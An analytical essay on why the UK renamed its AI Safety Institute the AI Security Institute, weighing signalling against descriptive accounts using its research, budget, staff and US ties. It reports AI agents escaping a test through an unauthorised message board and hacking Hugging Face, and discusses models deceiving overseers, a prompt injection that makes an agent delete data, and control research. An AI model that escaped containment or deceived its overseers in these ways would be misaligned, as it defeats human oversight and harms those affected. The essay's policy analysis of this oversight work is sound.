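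A study of investment funds separates the effect of a name from the effect of the work behind it more clearly. In *Changing Names with Style* (2005), Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Rau looked at mutual funds that had renamed themselves after a popular investment style. Over the following year these funds attracted about 28% more new money than expected, but their performance did not improve. Investors put in similar amounts whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name. Many apparently didn't check the holdings against the name, though they could have, just as anyone can check an institute's work programme against its name.

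These studies make the signalling view more plausible, since a new name can bring in money even if nothing else changes. But they measured how audiences reacted, not what managers intended. They also concern investors, many of whom were buying in a bubble, whereas the American officials who dealt with the British institute had already worked with its staff.

Public agencies have no share price, so researchers can't repeat this design with them and have to rely on single cases. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, changes of name accompanied changes in spending. In 1993 the Clinton administration removed "Defense" from the agency's name to emphasise technology with civilian uses. The agency was also running the Technology Reinvestment Project, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such technology. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they cut the project, and in 1996 they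 put "Defense" back.

### Washington's response

If Britain was sending Washington a signal, how the US acted afterwards should give some idea of whether it worked. The two institutes were already close. In late 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names, they jointly tested a model that its developer had not yet released, according to NIST.

The cooperation survived both name changes, at least on paper. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement that included continued work between the British institute and CAISI. Washington suspended the deal that December because of wider trade disputes, according to press reports. One institute's friendlier name evidently did not protect the relationship from disagreements over other issues.

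Companies kept working with both institutes. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that the two had studied what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and that the work had since expanded to AI agents. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both. These arrangements show that American companies were still willing to work with the British institute, which mattered a great deal to it. But they are poor evidence of cooperation between the British and American governments, because a company can sign separate agreements with two governments that barely cooperate.

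The clearest evidence is from July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two bodies published it a week after the model came out. They asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The AI Security Institute also lists the evaluation on its website.

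This contradicts a claim in Rost's paper, which predates the test. Rost wrote that the US "withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that this had weakened the international network. One of the two passages that make the claim gives no source. The other cites the AI Now Institute's statement of February 2025, in which Khlaaf did not discuss the US or joint testing. As a description of relations between the British and American institutes, the claim is wrong, because they were testing a model together in July 2026. Rost may have meant only the exercises that the network's members run as a group, and a test by two countries doesn't show whether the US withdrew from those. The US was still on the network's list of members in December 2025.

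Even so, the cooperation had changed. The joint test of late 2024 looked for dangers in a model before its release, with the developer's help. The test of 2026 measured how far a Chinese model lagged behind American ones at hacking, a subject that an administration focused on national security would readily support. The later test still required some trust from American companies, since the institutes tested the American models with certain safeguards switched off. Joint work was also not routine, as the American centre had assessed two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, in its own name earlier in the year.

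On this evidence, the new name may have succeeded as a signal, or it may have been unnecessary. The two institutes had shared interests and tools before 2025, and might have gone on working together if the British one had kept "safety" in its title. MacKenzie reported that when Britain announced the change, Carson argued that security and safety "go hand in hand".

By the spring of 2026, Britain was also using the institute to attract other partners. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) described a plan by Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada in a field dominated by the US and China. Kendall said that many governments had become interested in the institute because it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and shown that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

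## The view that the new names describe the work better

British ministers presented the new name as a correction and never described it as a message to Washington. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name "better reflects" the institute's focus and matched what the public would expect of such a body. By this account, the new name described work the institute was already doing, so that work should look much the same after February 2025 as before.

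In his written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle made the bolder claim that the team had "always focussed on" the institute's priorities. Hogarth had likewise said in the press release that the focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle's wording on bias also varied. He told Onwurah that the institute "will not focus" on it, which could mean that some work was about to stop, but he told Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre" on it, which suggests the team was already doing little work on bias.

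The UK government press release of 14 February fits less easily with the view that the new name merely corrected the old one. Alongside Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change, officials described the institute as "recast" and "revitalised" and called the announcement a "reset". They also made national security and protection from crime "founding principles" of British AI policy from that day. Press officers are expected to present announcements as new, so these words may mean little. The government's descriptions of the institute in 2023 are better evidence, because nobody yet had a reason to defend the word "security".

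### The founding description of 2023

The fullest early account is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament. Its statement that "Both AI safety and security are in scope" supports Kyle's argument. DSIT said the institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, and planned early evaluations in four areas. Tests of dual-use capabilities would look for abilities that help attackers as well as honest users, for example in hacking, biology and chemistry. Tests of societal impacts would cover psychological harm, privacy, biased outputs and discrimination. The other two areas were whether determined people could break a system's safeguards, and whether a model could escape human control by deceiving its operators, copying itself or adapting to attempts to stop it.

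"Security" describes the work on attackers and safeguards well, but not the work on societal impacts. DSIT's list of possible research projects included techniques for finding bias in training data. BusinessCloud reported at the launch that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In early 2024, AISI announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. The institute would be unlikely to appoint someone that senior to work on a subject outside its priorities, so Kyle's "always" was at best an exaggeration.

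The milder claim in the letter is better supported. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced results from tests of publicly available models in cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. In the same month, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quoted a statement that the institute aimed to develop evaluations "with an emphasis on national security-related risks". Biden was still president and the new name was nine months away, so the emphasis can't have been a response to Vance. This is probably the best evidence that the new name described work the institute was already doing.

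The work emphasised security, but it also included tests of what autonomous systems might do by themselves, which are an awkward fit for "security". The government's web page for the AI Security Institute now gives its mission as providing governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That sentence contains neither "safety" nor "security", and either name would suit it.

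### Two meanings of "security"

DSIT also defined its terms in 2023, and its definitions conflict with Kyle's use of "security". It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them. By these definitions, every risk on Kyle's list is a safety problem, including a terrorist using a model to design a chemical weapon and a fraudster using one to write emails.

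Kyle's letter also cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, which distinguishes safety from security in much the same way. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* quotes the report as defining safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and security as resilience to technical interference such as cyber-attacks.

So the new name is more accurate only if "security" has its political meaning, not DSIT's technical one. Most people who heard a minister use the word at the Munich Security Conference would have understood it politically, but TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* took the change to be about hacking, which is only one of the institute's subjects. "Safety" could also mislead, since TechRadar took it to include misinformation spread by chatbots, which is close to the subject ministers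 most wanted the institute to avoid. Kyle's claim about public expectations may therefore be right, but he gave Onwurah no evidence for it.

### Four test cases

Whether a harm counts as a safety issue, a security issue or both depends on how one defines the words. The table applies a broad and a narrow definition of each word to four cases. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* recommends the narrow definition of "safety", which covers only harm that nobody intended.

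| Case | Safety: any harm from AI | Safety: unintended harm only | Security: deliberate harm to people | Security: attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | Partly, if a flaw in the model made it possible | Yes | Only if the user defeats the model's safeguards |
| A criminal uses AI for fraud | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Usually not |
| An agent deletes data by mistake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
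| A model deceives its overseers | Yes | Yes | Only if the model counts as an enemy | Only if the model counts as an attacker |

The pathogen is the easiest case for Kyle to call a security problem, because the user means to do harm and the harm could be a national emergency. But it may also involve a safety failure. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests and it answered anyway, the model did not behave as designed, and fixing it would help with both safety and security.

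Testers often can't tell what a user intends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American centre. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. One might ask how to synthesise a protein, when the same process could produce a good material or a bad one. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right around half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The score doesn't depend on the intent of the person asking, so a laboratory could run this test as either safety or security work.

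In the fraud case, the model may not malfunction. A criminal asks for a polite email from a bank, and the model writes one as it would for the bank. Nobody has hacked the AI system or broken its safeguards, so this isn't a security problem in the technical sense. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* puts misuse where the two fields overlap. But fraud is a matter of security in the political sense, and Kyle gave it as one of his examples.

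An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as tidying a company's files. If it deletes the wrong folder by mistake, no attacker is involved, and "security" doesn't fit in either sense. The word would fit if an attacker had hidden an instruction in one of the files and the agent had followed it, because the deletion would then be sabotage. The company may not know which happened until it investigates. An institute that took only security cases would have to wait for the result before it knew whether to take the case.

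Opinion is most divided over whether a model that deceives its operators is a safety problem or a security problem. In 2023, DSIT listed deception of human operators under loss of control and described the failures it hoped to avoid as "accidents", which is the language of safety. Security specialists have long planned for malicious insiders, such as an employee who sells passwords, and a model that hides its actions from the people running it looks rather like one. Treating it as an insider helps because testers will then assume that it may try to cheat and will design their tests to catch it. But calling it a malicious insider implies an intent to harm that may be impossible to establish, and the cause may be a mistake in training.

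The broad meaning of "safety" covers all four cases, so it was the most accurate single word for the remit Kyle described, which still included risks from the models themselves. Under the narrow meaning, an institute with that remit would need both "safety" and "security" in its name. The new name alone would hardly suggest some of the institute's work. Three months after the renaming, techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, wrote that the institute was examining the autonomous behaviour of models, the potential for widespread disruption of society, and AI's influence on people's opinions.

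### Languages with one word for both

Some of this argument is lost in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese reader could see the same name before and after the British renaming in February 2025. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), opens with that renaming to show Chinese engineers the distinction.

Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, Zhao writes, but they have to explain it each time, and sometimes it gets lost. Suppose a carmaker argues that its self-driving system has a remedy for every hazard it has identified. A hacker could still get past the check on software updates and change how the car detects objects. If the documents call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, not who might attack the update system. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety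 and adopting *anbao*, a word already used in diplomacy for the protection of people and institutions, for security. The main obstacle is that Chinese laws and standards have used *anquan* for both for years. Zhao would leave their titles unchanged and have authors add the new term beside them.

Zhao's paper supports one part of the descriptive view, that "safety" and "security" stand for different kinds of work. Safety engineers analyse hazards and failure rates, while security engineers model threats and try to break in. But the paper doesn't support the British choice of "security". Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings do to it. Most of the British institute's tests assess what a model could do to the world, so by this rule they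 are safety tests.

French has the same problem. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010), which discusses systems such as railway signalling, says that *sécurité* translates both "safety" and "security" and confuses even well-informed readers. *Sûreté*, the obvious alternative, is worse because the nuclear industry uses it in a completely different sense. Some specialists resort to *sécurité innocuité* (harmlessness) and *sécurité confidentialité*.

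The German word *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security", so whoever writes the English has to choose each time. Germany's cyber-security agency, the BSI, has the word in its name. The BSI's English page *Artificial Intelligence* translates that name as the Federal Office for "Security" in Information Technology, but calls self-driving cars a "safety-relevant" field.

Some languages use one word for both safety and security, and engineers who work in them still protect trains from both faulty brakes and hackers. A country can therefore do both kinds of work without separate words for them, which makes it less likely that changing one English word could redirect an institute by itself. Any signal sent by changing "safety" to "security" would also have meant most to people who read the name in English.

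### The case for "measurement" and "evaluation"

One argument for the new names is that a body that tests models but can't declare them safe shouldn't call itself a safety body. It draws on warnings that the British institute and its department, DSIT, had been giving since 2023. DSIT wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system "safe" and were not a pass/fail test. The AI Security Institute later explained that the science was still too young for outside evaluators to certify models. The international network attributed its own new name to evolving priorities and the pace of AI, which explains very little.

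Tests can reveal a danger much more easily than they can rule one out. If testers get a model to carry out a cyber-attack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may have used the wrong instructions or tools. DSIT planned research on the second possibility, which would lead evaluators to underestimate a system. A company that advertises its model as "tested by the AI Safety Institute" might lead customers to think that the government has approved it, whereas "evaluated by" a measurement body sounds less like approval.

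The worry about misleading the public is reasonable, but the argument is weaker than it seems. Organisations often name themselves after what they hope to achieve. A road safety charity can't certify that a car is safe, but few people would call its name dishonest. The argument also doesn't support the British name, because testers who fail to break a model's safeguards haven't shown that the model is secure.

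The British institute's research also went beyond measurement. While it still had "safety" in its name, AISI planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, much like the one the carmaker made in Zhao's example. The institute concentrated on loss of control. Such an argument would use test results as part of the evidence for a conclusion about safety.

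The main objection to "measurement" is that it names a method without a purpose, and the network's own members give this some support. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they begin. They did not agree on whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluations don't always measure risk, as when a model is tested on a public benchmark. The old name implied a connection to harm, which was open to debate under the new one.

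Governments have given the work different purposes. Introducing the consensus document, AISI said that shared ways of understanding AI would build trust and support its adoption. The US centre, announcing the same document in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), said that American participation was meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". FedScoop reported that NIST had also renamed its AI consortium, following a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan for a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". Even so, the consortium's new task groups included ones on the old subjects of risks and bias.

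A defender could reply that this vagueness is useful, because ten governments that disagree about regulation may find it easier to cooperate on methods than on safety. Similarly, doctors and brewers can agree on how to make an accurate thermometer without agreeing on what to do with it. This is a good reason to choose such a name, but it is a diplomatic one, so it supports the signalling view at least as much as the view that the new names describe the work better.

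The American centre's present name is the hardest to defend as a description. "Super Intelligence" came from a government-wide campaign. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was answering questions about a nationwide halt to flights when he paused to correct a reporter who had said "AI". The chemistry benchmark shows how little one can learn about the centre's work from its changing names. The partnership with Scale dates from February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and the government chose chemistry from among its national security concerns. Either "safety" or "security" would have described the project, but the centre's name contained neither word when the benchmark came out. In November 2026, ABC News still used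 "safety" in its headline, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), presumably because readers would understand it.

### What each view predicts

If the mission changed, the work should have shifted when the name did or soon afterwards. Under both the signalling and descriptive views, the work should have continued as before, so evidence from after the renaming can't easily separate them. Earlier evidence is more useful, because the new name was a better description only if the work already matched it, whereas a government can send a signal whatever its institute has been doing.

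The views are also compatible. Kyle may have picked a word that described the work well, and picked it that month because of Vance. If the British institute drifted towards security during 2024, the new name was accurate when he announced it, as the descriptive view holds. Critics would then be right that the mission had changed since 2023, but wrong about when it changed.

| Evidence | If the mission really changed | If the name was a signal | If the name describes the work better |
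|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Work shifts with the new name or soon after it | Name follows political pressure, and work stays on its earlier course | Work matches the new name well before the change |
| Spending | Money moves from accidents and social harms to crime, defence or promoting industry | Shares stay much the same, though the total may be safer from cuts | Security or testing already takes most of the money |
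| Staff | Safety researchers leave, and recruits come from policing, defence or industry | The same people stay, perhaps with new job titles | Specialists in security or testing are already in the majority |
| Publications | Fewer on the abandoned subjects, and perhaps more secrecy | Press releases use new words, while technical papers cover the same subjects | Earlier papers already concentrate on what the new name mentions |

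## What the UK institute did before and after its renaming

AISI set out its plans in 2023, reported on its first year in May 2024 and has kept publishing tests and research under its new name, so readers can compare its work before and after the February 2025 renaming. Only some of the measures that ministers announced with the new name changed what the institute did.

### The measures announced with the name

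The clearest addition in the UK government press release was the criminal misuse team, whose subjects would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute had already planned some work on crime. In its 2023 founding paper, DSIT promised to test whether models helped with "cyber-criminality", and in May 2024 AISI was building tests of whether AI agents could help someone commit a cybercrime from start to finish. But fraud and child abuse were not among the 2023 evaluation priorities, so the team took the institute into a new field.

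The institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory may have begun before it was announced. The press release described the partnership in the future tense, but ten days later Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory on what AI can do in dual-use science, and that the institute would "continue" to work with partners across government. The two bodies are unlikely to have become close in ten days, so the press release was probably presenting existing work as new. Khlaaf saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards defence, but if it predated the new name, that turn came earlier than she thought.

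The agreement with Anthropic hardly concerned the institute. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it, and it covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research. In the same press release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would "continue" to work with the institute on evaluations. But the agreement gives critics a reason to worry about conflicts of interest, because the same department was seeking investment from the company while its institute tested the company's models.

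Kyle's letter told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction the press release had left out. Open models, which anyone can download and run, had been in scope since 2023, so the instruction was a matter of emphasis. The institute followed it. Its home page features a comparison in which two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

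The remaining measure excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. This and the criminal misuse team were the only announcements that day that clearly changed its programme.

### The research agenda

The institute's main lines of work developed as follows.

| Line of work | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tested by May 2024 | Harder tests, including attacks on whole simulated networks | Grew |
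| Chemistry and biology | Tested by May 2024 | Still a stated priority | Continued |
| Safeguards | Tested by May 2024 | A listed research area | Continued |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Planned in 2023, tested by May 2024 | Research on control, oversight and AI that builds AI | Grew |
| Alignment | General plans for research on safer systems | A listed research area with its own grant fund | Grew |
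| Persuasion | Planned in 2023 | Large study published in *Science* | Grew |
| Societal resilience | Programme announced in May 2024 | A listed research area | Continued |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the priorities of 2023 | New team with the Home Office | Began |
| Bias and discrimination | Planned in 2023, with a small test by February 2024 | Excluded by ministers | Ended |

The AI Security Institute's "about" page gives seven examples of its research areas. Cyber misuse and safeguards concern attackers. Alignment, control and autonomy concern what models do by themselves, while human influence and societal resilience cover harms that may or may not involve anyone hostile. The list is a poor match for the claim that the institute gave up safety for security, and for the claim that "security" describes its work better.

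The list leaves out the criminal misuse team, as well as chemistry and biology, which Kyle put first among his examples of serious risks. With both added, four of the nine areas plainly concern attackers. That is a large minority of the subjects, though those areas may account for a larger share of the staff.

### Bias and persuasion

The exclusion of bias ended a small amount of existing work. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, describes an ordinary bias test in which AISI asked a chatbot for career advice for teenagers from different backgrounds. The suggestions changed with the parents' wealth. AISI's headline tests three months later did not cover bias, so the subject was already marginal before any minister excluded it.

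The institute also lost contacts who might have kept asking about societal impacts, and such questions from outsiders can keep a marginal subject going in an organisation for years. DSIT had planned for the institute's work on societal impacts to build on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing Institute, the government's own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and two academic programmes on responsible AI. None of them appears among the partners that Kyle named in February 2025.

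Persuasion began under the same heading but had a very different fate. The founding paper listed it twice, as a societal impact and as an ability that hostile groups could use in disinformation campaigns. In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's study of it, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people gave their opinion on a political issue, discussed it with one of 19 models and then gave their opinion again. Extra training for persuasiveness and instructions to use more facts and evidence made the models considerably more convincing. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

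The study of how chatbots change political opinions went ahead, although a ministry that wanted its institute to stay well away from freedom of speech might have stopped it. The exclusion was therefore narrower in practice than it sounded. A study of this size may have been in preparation before the renaming. If so, it shows that the line of work survived, but is weaker evidence that managers would have begun it afterwards. They did begin other work of this kind, on a question that matters even when no terrorist or fraudster is involved. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of how AI systems respond, in speech and text and in five languages, when people try to find out whether they are talking to a machine.

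Bias and persuasion are both social harms, and neither fits neatly under "security". But bias had become a partisan issue in Washington, while the persuasion of voters by machines had an obvious link to hostile states. This suggests that ministers were trying to avoid the partisan issue. Political sensitivity therefore predicts what happened to each subject better than the distinction between safety and security does. This gives some support to the signalling view, at least as an explanation of why bias was excluded.

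### Alignment and control

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend. It was a large part of what early researchers meant by "AI safety", so if the institute had really changed its mission from safety to security, we would expect its alignment work to have shrunk.

The institute's funding for outside research grew after the renaming, and its largest known grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays for safety research. Before the renaming, the government had put £8.5 million into the programme on societal resilience that it announced at the Seoul summit. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund under the new name, which offered up to £200,000 for each project and covered both the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. The Alignment Project followed in July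 2025, five months after the renaming, with about £15 million for outside researchers and partners that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

Companies and foreign partners supplied part of the fund's money, so its total doesn't measure the British government's own priorities. But the institute set up the fund and also does alignment research with its own staff, and both facts are evidence against the view that its mission changed.

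The institute also works on control, which its page describes as overseeing AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". An employer unsure whether to trust a new accountant might ask a colleague to countersign every payment, and control researchers look for similar precautions against models. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee as they became more capable. Control researchers assume the worst of a model, as security specialists do of an insider, but the danger they address is the one that DSIT categorised as loss of control in 2023.

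### Tests of cyber-attacks

Cyber work grew faster than any other part of the institute's published work, but this is limited evidence about the effect of the new name, because the models improved so quickly that a testing body with any name would have had to build harder tests. In May 2024 AISI reported that models struggled in some of the areas it tested. By 2026 it had found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up.

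The institute builds imitation company networks (cyber ranges) and lets AI models attack them. A model first defeated one in April 2026, on a small network with weak defences. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had defeated its most difficult network in every attempt they finished. The network had been hardened and contained no planted weaknesses. A typical successful attack by the newer model cost $168.

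The conditions favoured the attackers. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the testers intended. The result is still a large change in eight months, and the sort of finding a ministry would want from a body with "security" in its name. But all three views of the renaming predict such work, and the institute was already doing a simpler version of it when its name still contained "safety".

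### Budget and staff

The institute at first attracted slightly less money after its renaming, although the theory of securitisation predicts that having "security" in its name should attract more. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute received £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025. DSIT (2025) later published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. The department said the money would "maintain current operations". Of the nine organisations and programmes in its table, only the institute's funding and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes were due to fall in 2026/27.

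In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute a larger sum, an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. This was half as much as the whole four-year settlement. The new name might have helped, but it had been in use for twenty months by then, and AI systems had become much better at hacking in the meantime. Ministers were also spending heavily on AI and security in general, and most of the new money went to other bodies. The same announcement gave £295 million to a biosecurity initiative, a "cyber shield" and a centre for finding weaknesses in important computer systems.

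The institute's staff grew steadily both before and after Kyle changed its name. In June 2023 the department had one AI researcher. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff and tests of more than 30 advanced models.

The backgrounds of the institute's staff are better evidence of its mission than their number. If the mission had changed, we would expect safety researchers to have left and people from policing and defence to have replaced them. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, two of the three research directors in 2024, were still leading research in 2026, Irving as chief scientist. The third, Yarin Gal, is no longer on the institute's list of leaders. Jade Leung stayed on as chief technology officer through the renaming and also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

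The institute moved somewhat closer to the intelligence services. In 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, was already on AISI's advisory board in May 2024, as was a deputy national security adviser. The board also included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about loss of control, who was still a member two years later. By November 2026 the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

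### The dispute over access to models

If the new name was meant to keep the institute in favour with Washington, as the signalling view holds, it should have helped to protect the institute's early access to unreleased models, which was what it most needed from America.

In September 2026 that access stopped for a time. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. A senior American official justified the policy by saying "they're American companies", and said it applied to every new frontier model.

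Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days. They point out that only legislation could give the institute a right to see models, so it had to wait for the two governments to settle the matter.

The new name gave the institute little protection, since it still lost access for 17 days. The official's explanation concerned the order in which governments saw the models and didn't suggest any dislike of the institute, so the episode doesn't show that the name failed as a signal in 2025. Under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, it might have lost access for the same 17 days or for longer.

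Britain's choice of the word "security" probably had little effect on the American cyber office's insistence on seeing a new model first, because the models' growing ability to break into networks gave that office a strong reason to insist anyway. One could argue that the word made matters slightly worse. Governments share research on accidents fairly freely, since a faulty brake endangers everyone and knowing about it helps no enemy, but they guard security information closely, even from allies. Once both countries treated a new model as a matter of national security, it was natural for the American office to insist on seeing it first.

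### Whether the institute is still fit for purpose

The dispute added to an argument about what the institute was for. In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), an article in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, had raised a similar question in a letter to the AI minister, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and had then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

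That incident is hard to classify as either safety or security. The break-in at Hugging Face was a security problem, but the attackers were AI agents that OpenAI had failed to contain, the kind of accident safety researchers had worried about for years. An institute that took its new name literally and studied only human attackers could have explained little about how the agents got out.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been highly effective but depends too much on its relations with a few American companies. They suggest that it should help British firms become trusted testers of AI, and that it should study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They warn against spreading its technical staff too thin and don't want it to become a research funder, although it had already partly become one through the Alignment Project.

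They also say that helping the testing industry would go beyond the institute's "current remit as a security research body" and would need a deliberate political decision. This is one of the few times anyone cites the narrower description as a limit on what the institute may do. The founding paper of 2023 described a wider role, in which the institute would build tools for governance and keep information flowing between companies, governments and the public. Assurance would have fitted more easily into that role. The language of security may therefore be affecting ideas about the institute's future, though it had little visible effect on the research already under way.

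Leung changed jobs during this period. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. Leung would remain as vice-chair, advise the government's new AI Taskforce on security and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The institute was losing the daily attention of someone who had helped to build it and had direct access to the prime minister, but nothing in the announcement links the move to the dispute or to the institute's direction. The announcement repeatedly uses the phrase "AI safety and security", which may suggest that neither word was considered sufficient alone.

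### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute sent Andy Burnham, the prime minister, a four-page letter warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of senior MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said it was highly uncertain about this and about whether AI could ever build better AI without any human involvement.

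That last possibility is known as recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, explains that better AI can do more of the research, which in turn produces better AI. People still decide which questions to pursue and which results to trust, but they are handing over more of the work in between. If progress speeds up, testers may not have time to find out what one generation of models can do before the next arrives.

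Outside evidence supported the warning. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote to MPs on Anthropic's behalf about a study by METR, an independent evaluation group that had seen the company's internal data. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agreed but refused to give MPs the parts of the report it had blacked out.

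The letter is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that the institute did not abandon safety. Its main subject is a risk that does not depend on a criminal, terrorist or hostile state. It also follows directly from the plans of 2023, when DSIT wrote under the heading of loss of control that the institute might track "the ability to leverage AI systems to create more powerful systems". The institute was telling the prime minister about that ability three years later, after its renaming and several changes of minister.

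The primer gives equal attention to two concerns, and so did Burnham. One is that faster progress would bring forward AI that can help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, which a supporter of the new name could cite as a security matter. The other is people's shrinking role in the process. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government's main principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham also promised to seek an international agreement on "AI safety" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Kyle had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, and nobody proposed restoring it, even though the prime minister was using it in speeches again.

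### Whether the title helped or hurt

By the end of 2026 the institute was highly regarded at home. Burnham called it "a global asset", offered its expertise to other countries and asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. He also credited Rishi Sunak with "establishing the AI Security Institute", evidently regarding it as the same body as the AI Safety Institute that Sunak had founded.

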